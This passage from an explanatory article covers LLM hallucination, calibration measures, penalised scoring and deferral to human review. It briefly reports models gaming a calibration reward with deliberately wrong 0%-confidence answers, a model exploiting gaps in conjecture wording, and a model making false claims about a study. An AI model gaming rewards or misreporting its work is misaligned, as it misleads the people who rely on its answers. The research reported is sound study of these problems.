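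Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people asking ordinary questions rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The scoring rule also covers only answering and abstaining, but a model can write "I would guess" or leave out a detail it is unsure of.

### An experiment with stated penalties

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. The safeguard asks a model each question twice and has the same model judge whether the two answers are consistent. It returns the first answer if they are and abstains if they are not. The researchers ran four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the safeguard. The table shows average points per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

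| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

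The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowered for every model. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the instructions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score, even with no penalty. The no-penalty result is weaker evidence, because the researchers changed the safeguard for that case. Abstaining can't improve the score when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard helped whether or not the question mentioned the penalty, so much of the benefit comes from penalising errors at all.

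Stating the penalty had a clearer effect on the models without the safeguard. Under a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Neither model was changed, so both could already abstain more selectively when the instructions stated the penalty.

But they abstained far too rarely. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero under penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The safeguard can also fail, because two matching answers can both be wrong, as Ding's measurements of repeated answers showed.

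### Could a model stop hallucinating altogether?

Some researchers argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, reviews the main proof, which Ziwei Xu and colleagues published in 2024. They count any difference between a model's output and a single correct answer as a hallucination. They show that for any language model there is a possible world, defined by a list of correct answers, in which the model is wrong infinitely often. To construct this world, they choose correct answers that differ from the model's outputs.

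Suzuki and colleagues replied that infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of all answers. If a model were wrong only on questions number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million questions. They prove that with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as desired. The training data must represent the questions people will ask, however, and such data may not exist for facts that appear once or never.

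A simpler reply is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates, using a calculator and a database of known answers and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the preprint, adds in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about it, that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

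Bowen Xu also rejects the 2024 proof, partly because it counts "I don't know" as an error, but he doubts that abstaining is enough. A system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1*2 even if that problem was not in its training data. Any system that goes beyond its data will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion, because the world can differ from the data in ways nobody foresaw. Adding a second model to detect errors does not remove the problem, since the detector also has to judge cases it has never seen.

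Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They show that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data cannot prevent this while it keeps producing such statements. The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. These assumptions fit birthdays well but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a new sum and be right.

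These positions are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A system that tries to answer every question will make some errors, but it can avoid them all by answering few enough questions. None of the proofs gives a figure for how low the error rate can go in a system that still answers most of what people ask, which is what matters in practice.

### What search and other tools change

Many chatbots can now search the web or a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then read a rare fact instead of recalling it, which is much easier, as Hu and colleagues found when they supplied both scientists' profiles. Other tools help with other kinds of error, such as a short program that counts the letters in a word however the model divides it into tokens.

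Retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not remove the reason to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess over "I don't know". Searches can also return the wrong page, or the model can misread the right one. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are built on a search engine but still gave some wrong answers in Oumi's test.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request to find the right material. They add that a model that misjudges its own knowledge will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should.

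### How often current models guess

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and they designed AA-Omniscience to measure guessing directly. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models cannot use any tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough. The test reports two main measures besides accuracy:

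net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being correct. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, so it can be very different from the share of all questions that the model got wrong.

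In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. As of December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, as the leader in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between these figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, which is roughly 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%.

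Argon therefore gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions, about a third of Fable's figure or less. But it must also have given fewer right answers than Fable. Fable has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of them is 64, so Argon's net score is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means Argon's accuracy is at most about 66%.

Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Argon answered 60% of questions correctly and 1.6% wrongly. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score 58 and Fable 67. With a penalty of 3, Argon would score 55 and Fable 43. These scores would hold only if neither model changed its behaviour, and Fable might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

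A low hallucination rate does not show that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. According to OpenAI, one reason small models can do well on this measure is that a model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

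Models have improved a great deal at both answering correctly and abstaining when they do not know. In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth out of 36. GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of them wrongly. In later results from Artificial Analysis on the older questions, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The leading models now do better than that on a harder set of questions.

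Rankings also seem to have begun to reward abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the company's main index of overall ability in September 2026, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. The report lists lower hallucination as one of the two main reasons for the gain.

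## How far can a model's confidence be trusted?

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it has a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. These estimates can be too high or too low overall, or they can be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model can have one problem without the other, so researchers measure the two separately.

### Four measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 70%. It gets three of the first five right and one of the second five. Its average confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 40%, so it is badly calibrated.

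Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For two groups of equal size with gaps of 30 and 50 points, the ECE is 0.40.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a perfect score is 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The ten answers average 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored with 50% confidence in every answer, however many were right.

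The AUROC, called the AUC in the X-ray example, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The four right and six wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Confidence scores assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

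Someone who knew this model's record could replace every "90%" with 60% and every "70%" with 20%. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.20, but the AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the order of the answers would not change. A model that assigned 40% to every answer would have the opposite problem, with an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, like the system in the clinic example that gave every patient the same probability.

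### One hundred conjectures

A study of open problems in mathematics shows how far the two properties can diverge. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to choose 50 obscure and 50 moderately well-known conjectures, and to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It stated its chances on 12 August 2026 and worked on the problems until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. A proof checker verified the solutions.

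The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, three were not clear true-or-false statements, and in two the wording lacked a condition and the model had exploited the gap. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
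|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than if the model had said 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems where it gave itself at least a 75% chance of being right, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems could expect about two solutions by choosing at random, but would have got four by choosing the ones where the model was most confident.

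Dividing every forecast by six would have cut the ECE to about 0.06 and the Brier score to 0.09 without changing the ranking. That correction uses the final results, so nobody could have made it in advance. Forecasting 10% for every problem would also have given a Brier score of 0.09, so nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the percentages rather than from the ranking.

The way the problems were chosen probably explains part of the gap, because choosing the highest estimates also chooses the largest overestimates. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, but estimates its chance at 5% for 900 of them and 55% for the other 100. Its average estimate is exactly right. But if it lists only the problems with estimates above 50%, its average estimate for those is 55%, and it will solve about 10% of them.

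The forecasts are still overconfident, because a calibrated model would solve 60% of the problems it rates at 60%, even if those were the only ones anyone looked at. But because of how the problems were selected, we can infer little from the 51-point gap about how overconfident the model would be on problems that someone else picked, and nothing about its forecasts below 50%.

The evidence for good ranking is also weaker than one might expect from 87 problems. Five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument, each of which settled a group of linked problems. Eight of the nine solved problems were in the obscure half of the list, and the only one in the other half had a forecast of 50%, the lowest allowed. Khaitan and colleagues did not report how much effort the model put into each problem. If it put more effort into those it rated highly, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

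In many of the failures, the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement that it then could not prove. Its one 90% forecast failed this way. A plausible first step had raised its stated confidence nearly as much as a full proof should.

### Confidence on other tasks

Results on ordinary questions can be much better. *Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, calculations, the exact wording of books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. With four options, a model that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.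 Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367.

The near tie at the top makes the models' confidence estimates look slightly better than they are, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Judging each question separately therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. There was only one volunteer, so the comparison does not show how people in general would do.

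How far a model's confidence can be trusted depends greatly on the task, even for versions of the same model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% and was right 89% of the time, although only 13 of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were correct. The grading software sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller.

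In a third task, models were often confident in wrong answers. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match each of three short exam answers about happiness to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, but its average confidence was 88%.

Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was correct, and the correlation was weak (0.12). For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, confidence was unrelated to correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the 2024 model GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. This can happen when one misleading cue drives both the answer and the confidence. For example, if a model treats formal writing as a sign of adulthood, it will be more confident in the wrong age when a teenager's answer seems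 more formal. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they go against stereotype, so the study shows that models can be more confident when they are wrong, but not how often this happens.

The three studies that used GPT-5.6 Sol, or its Ultra version, found three different combinations of calibration and ranking.

| Task | Average confidence | Success rate | Did confidence help rank the answers? |
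|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Yes |
| Financial documents | 98.5% | 83% | Hardly, since every answer got at least 90% |
| Ages of writers | 64% | 63% | No |

The model's average confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly on the writers' ages, even though its individual confidence figures were useless there. The match was worst on the conjectures, where the individual figures did help. A model's calibration on one task is therefore a poor guide to what its percentages mean on another.

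### Where overconfidence comes from

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper, reported that newer classifiers made fewer errors than older ones but had worse calibration. One possible explanation for their overconfidence is the log loss used in training. If a classifier gives the correct label for a training photograph a probability of 0.90, raising that probability to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A network with enough parameters can do this for nearly every training example, including those it has in effect memorised. It then gives similarly extreme probabilities to labels for new photographs, on which it makes more mistakes.

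The 2017 paper recommended a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a fixed number called the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on examples kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 from the first example become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, so the answer is still "cat". *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most later classifiers were only slightly overconfident on familiar kinds of data but became more overconfident as the data became less like their training data. A temperature fitted on one hospital's scans may therefore be too low for another's.

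Post-training seems to be the main cause of overconfidence in language models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of their answer probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself, and a small part from formatting the question as a chat.

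Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why a model's confidence depends on how it was trained. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, but a reward for correct answers doesn't favour probabilities that match. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the rest. The model is right most often, and so gets the most reward, if it always answers A. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The reward improves the model's answers, but the probabilities no longer show how uncertain those answers are.

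Further training on example answers can restore some of that information. Xie and colleagues took a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reward training and trained it on correct answers, many of which it had written itself. The average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. Continuing the reward training on the same data instead made the model's confidence less reliable.

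Models also rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When models replied with a percentage, their confidence in the same answer was on average 18 percentage points higher if it appeared as their own. The difference was 27 points when they chose from a scale of words between "very low" and "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error without retraining.

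The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers tested all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence was likely to improve calibration. In real conversations, a model usually gives answers it has chosen, and more of them are right.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found little sign that a model has special insight into its own answers. They trained two models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether each would answer a question correctly, and neither was better at predicting itself. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen had learned more of the right answers.

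A record of past results was much more useful. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the right and wrong answers of eight models, including its own. When Qwen predicted whether answers from Google's Gemma3-27B were correct, its ECE was 0.03 and its AUROC was 0.87. Gemma's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if its answer was right, had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.71. The trained Qwen model was less reliable on new types of question until the researchers adjusted it with a few examples of them.

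### Token probabilities

Software with access to a model's token probabilities can use them instead of asking the model how sure it is. This works best when one token settles the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared measures of confidence across seven languages and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then verbal expressions such as "fairly sure", and finally stated percentages.

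This ranking does not always hold. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, but in English the two were about equal. Findings also differ on how post-training affects stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that it improved calibration, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it worsened calibration, perhaps because they also asked about options the models would not have chosen.

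Token probabilities become less useful when a model reasons before it answers. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer is 6", the model is mostly copying when it writes the final "6", so that token gets a probability near 100%, however doubtful the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.36 for the answer tokens of such a model. Their AUROC was still 0.72, so small differences near the top of the scale helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

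Poorly calibrated confidence scores can be enough for deciding which answers need more work. Xie and colleagues had a model look up background text only when its confidence was low. The model got 95% of the accuracy gain that searching could provide while doing 58% of the searches.

### Confidence in a meaning

A token probability applies to one wording of an answer, but a user wants to know whether the claim is true. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, as self-consistency does, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

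By this measure, base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, and small models did as well as large ones. This is surprising because nobody trains a model to match its confidence in a meaning to its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from the log loss. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in a meaning. Lowering the combined probability of that answer's wordings from 70% to 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.02. Training tends to make improvements this simple, provided the model can estimate which answer it will give before it starts to write.

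The condition matters because a model working through a hard problem step by step often cannot predict its answer at the start. Base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident in mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers. Reward-based post-training usually caused overconfidence, as the example with answers A and B would suggest. Good calibration is therefore mainly limited to base models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Few people use base models, and current chatbots often write out their reasoning before answering.

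Semantic entropy uses the same grouped answers to detect likely hallucinations. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the method draws several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value means the model gives a different answer each time, as it might for an obscure person's birthday.

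A low value is much weaker evidence that the answer is true, because the score depends only on the model's own answers. A model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a perfect score of 0. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, the subset of hallucinations in which the false answer varies from one attempt to the next. The measure would miss errors like the ones GPT-4.1 kept repeating in Ding's study.

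### Rewarding honest confidence

If rewards for correct answers cause overconfidence, developers could reward good confidence estimates too. Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence q with each answer and gave it this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the penalty is the Brier score for that answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if it is 100%. In general, a model with a chance p of being right gets its highest average score, p², when its stated confidence is p. Since p² rises with p, the scoring also favors the answer most likely to be right.

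They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. With a reward for correctness alone, the model was 63.0% accurate, with an ECE of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%, and the ECE was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the ECE averaged 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 before either kind of training. Most of the improvement over the correctness reward carried over to new kinds of question, though an ECE of 0.21 is still large.

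The penalty has to be the right size. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that doubling it can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success then earns 0.30 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. A model that answered such questions this way would be perfectly calibrated on them, because its stated confidence of 0% would match its accuracy.

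Small models learned to do this. On the hardest questions in one test, a Qwen model's accuracy was 21.0% after training on correctness alone, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the double penalty. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Many users would prefer that to a guess, but a plausible false answer with the same confidence would earn the same reward.

Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalised scores over a range of penalties produces rewards that avoid this problem, so the stated penalties proposed for tests could also be a basis for training. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the correctness reward were the most overconfident. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, on questions whose answers software can mark as right or wrong.

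### A confident tone is not a measurement

None of these measures depends on how confident a text sounds. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is grammatical and nearly every word in it is easy to predict, but it is false. A model's output can also give a low percentage in firm prose, or sound hesitant about something the model nearly always gets right.

Sánchez reports that while helping to prepare his paper, Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results and, in the same exchange, made three false claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. In Lee's study, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and highest confidence when guessing ages from the texts alone, yet it gave the most self-critical explanations after learning the true ages, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions.

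Words such as "likely" express confidence less exactly than numbers do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 of these expressions into percentages and compared the results with earlier studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but usually gave them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people, whose answers tend to cluster near zero and near 50%. A user and a chatbot can therefore both call a side effect "possible" but mean quite different probabilities. The experiment measured only how models interpret the words, so a model could match the human scale perfectly and still call something "likely" that happens one time in ten.

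## When is the most likely answer the wrong one to act on?

The best action depends on both how likely each answer is and how much harm each possible mistake would cause. When one mistake is much worse than another, the best action can go against the most likely answer, even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### Weighing probabilities by costs

The expected loss of an action is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The expected-loss rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a growth a 95% probability of being benign. Missing a cancer has a loss of 100, a needless biopsy has a loss of 1, and correct decisions have no loss.

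| Action | Cost if benign (95%) | Cost if cancer (5%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as benign | 0 | 100 | 5.00 |
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The biopsy is the better choice, even though 19 out of 20 such biopsies will find nothing. If q is the probability of cancer, treating the growth as benign has an expected loss of 100q, and a biopsy has an expected loss of 1 − q. The two are equal when q is 1/101, so a biopsy is better whenever the probability of cancer is above about 1%. More generally, if a missed case costs M and a needless intervention costs N, it is better to intervene when:

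q > N / (N + M)

Always acting on the more probable of two answers means using a 50% threshold, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. With the costs above, the detector for a rare condition becomes worth using, even though only 9% of its alarms were right. Following up every alarm would cost 999 for the false alarms, plus 100 for the one patient the detector missed. Declaring everyone healthy would produce far fewer errors, but missing all 100 patients would cost 10,000.

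Whether to do a biopsy depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which a classifier cannot learn from images of growths. If missing a cancer were only 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy would rise to a 9% risk of cancer, and the patient with a 5% risk would be better off without one. Software that displays only "benign" leaves out the probability a doctor needs to make this choice.

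### When to ask for a review

Often there is another option, which is to send the case to a person. Suppose an error costs 1, a review costs d, and the reviewer is always right. If the system's top answer has probability p, returning it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while a review costs d. A review is therefore worthwhile when:

1 − p > d

Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, a system that is penalized 0.2 for a review and 1 for a wrong answer should answer by itself only when it is more than 80% sure. The penalties proposed for wrong answers on language model tests work the same way, except that the model abstains instead of sending the question for review.

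*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the loss from a review to vary from case to case. The two kinds of error can also carry different losses. Suppose a specialist who is never wrong could examine the growth at a loss of 0.5. If q is the probability of cancer, the expected losses would be 100q for treating the growth as benign, 1 − q for a biopsy and 0.5 for the specialist. The specialist is the best choice when q is between 0.5% and 50%, so the patient with a 5% risk should see the specialist before anyone orders a biopsy.

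Selective prediction applies a confidence threshold to a stream of cases. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a calibrated system receives 1,000 cases, and its confidence is 98% on 600 of them, 85% on 300 and 60% on 100. The table shows the expected results if an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1.

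| Cases sent to review | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.7% | 97 |
| Confidence below 80% | 90% | 6.3% | 67 |
| Confidence below 90% | 60% | 2.0% | 52 |
| All | 0% | no answers | 100 |

Chow's rule picks the third policy, which has the lowest total cost.

*GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model trained with help from reasoning models, distinguishes this kind of deferral from a model's "I don't know". The software's operator sets a threshold after the model has produced its probabilities and can change it at any time, whereas a model learns to abstain during training. An operator can use both. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Relying on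 an external threshold may therefore be less of a disadvantage than such comparisons suggest.

### When the confidence or the reviewer is wrong

Chow's rule can fail badly if the probabilities are miscalibrated. Suppose the 600 answers with 98% confidence are right only 80% of the time. The system would still return all of them and make 120 errors instead of the expected 12. The total cost would be 160, more than the cost of reviewing everything.

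An error in a probability changes the decision under Chow's rule only if it moves the probability across the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a review costs 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Reporting 0.82 when the true figure is 0.75 does more harm, because the two figures fall on opposite sides of the 0.8 threshold and the system answers a case it should have sent to review.

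If a system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, its operator can also use past results to choose a threshold for accepting answers, without treating the confidence scores as probabilities. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) tries different thresholds on questions with known answers. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, allowing for chance. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit within the user's target. For example, if 10 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but a 95% upper limit is about 3.4%, which is too high for a target of 3%. With 100 errors in 5,000 answers, the limit falls to about 2.4%. No threshold helps much when confidence is unrelated to correctness, as it was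 for some models guessing writers' ages.

The reviewer can also be wrong. If a reviewer who works without seeing the system's answer has an error rate of r, a review costs d + r in total, so it is worthwhile only when 1 − p > d + r. With d = 0.05 and r = 0.10, the system's chance of error must exceed 15%. Sending this reviewer an answer with a 10% chance of error would cost money without changing the error rate.

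A reviewer who does see the system's answer can fail in two ways. Suppose the reviewer accepts a wrong answer with probability m and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability f. If e is the system's chance of error, the chance of error after the review is e × m + (1 − e) × f. The review is worthwhile if this, plus the cost d, is less than e, which simplifies to:

e > (d + f) / (1 − m + f)

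The table shows the threshold when a review costs 0.05.

| Wrong answers the reviewer misses (m) | Right answers the reviewer spoils (f) | Review when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 13% |
| 80% | 2% | 32% |

A less reliable reviewer should therefore see fewer cases, and errors in the unreviewed cases go uncorrected. Reviewed answers can also stay risky. If a reviewer misses half of all errors and changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones, an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong before review still has a 21% chance of being wrong afterwards.

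The values of m and f have to come from the kind of case that reviewers receive. A threshold sends them the cases that are hardest for the system, which may also be hard for people, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary cases can be much lower than their error rate on these.

### Returning a set of answers

A system can also express doubt by returning several answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's output into a set of answers with a guarantee. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it, for a chosen error level α:

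P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, at least 90% of the sets contain the true answer on average. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not train on, for instance 99 photographs.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
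3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new photograph, return every answer whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

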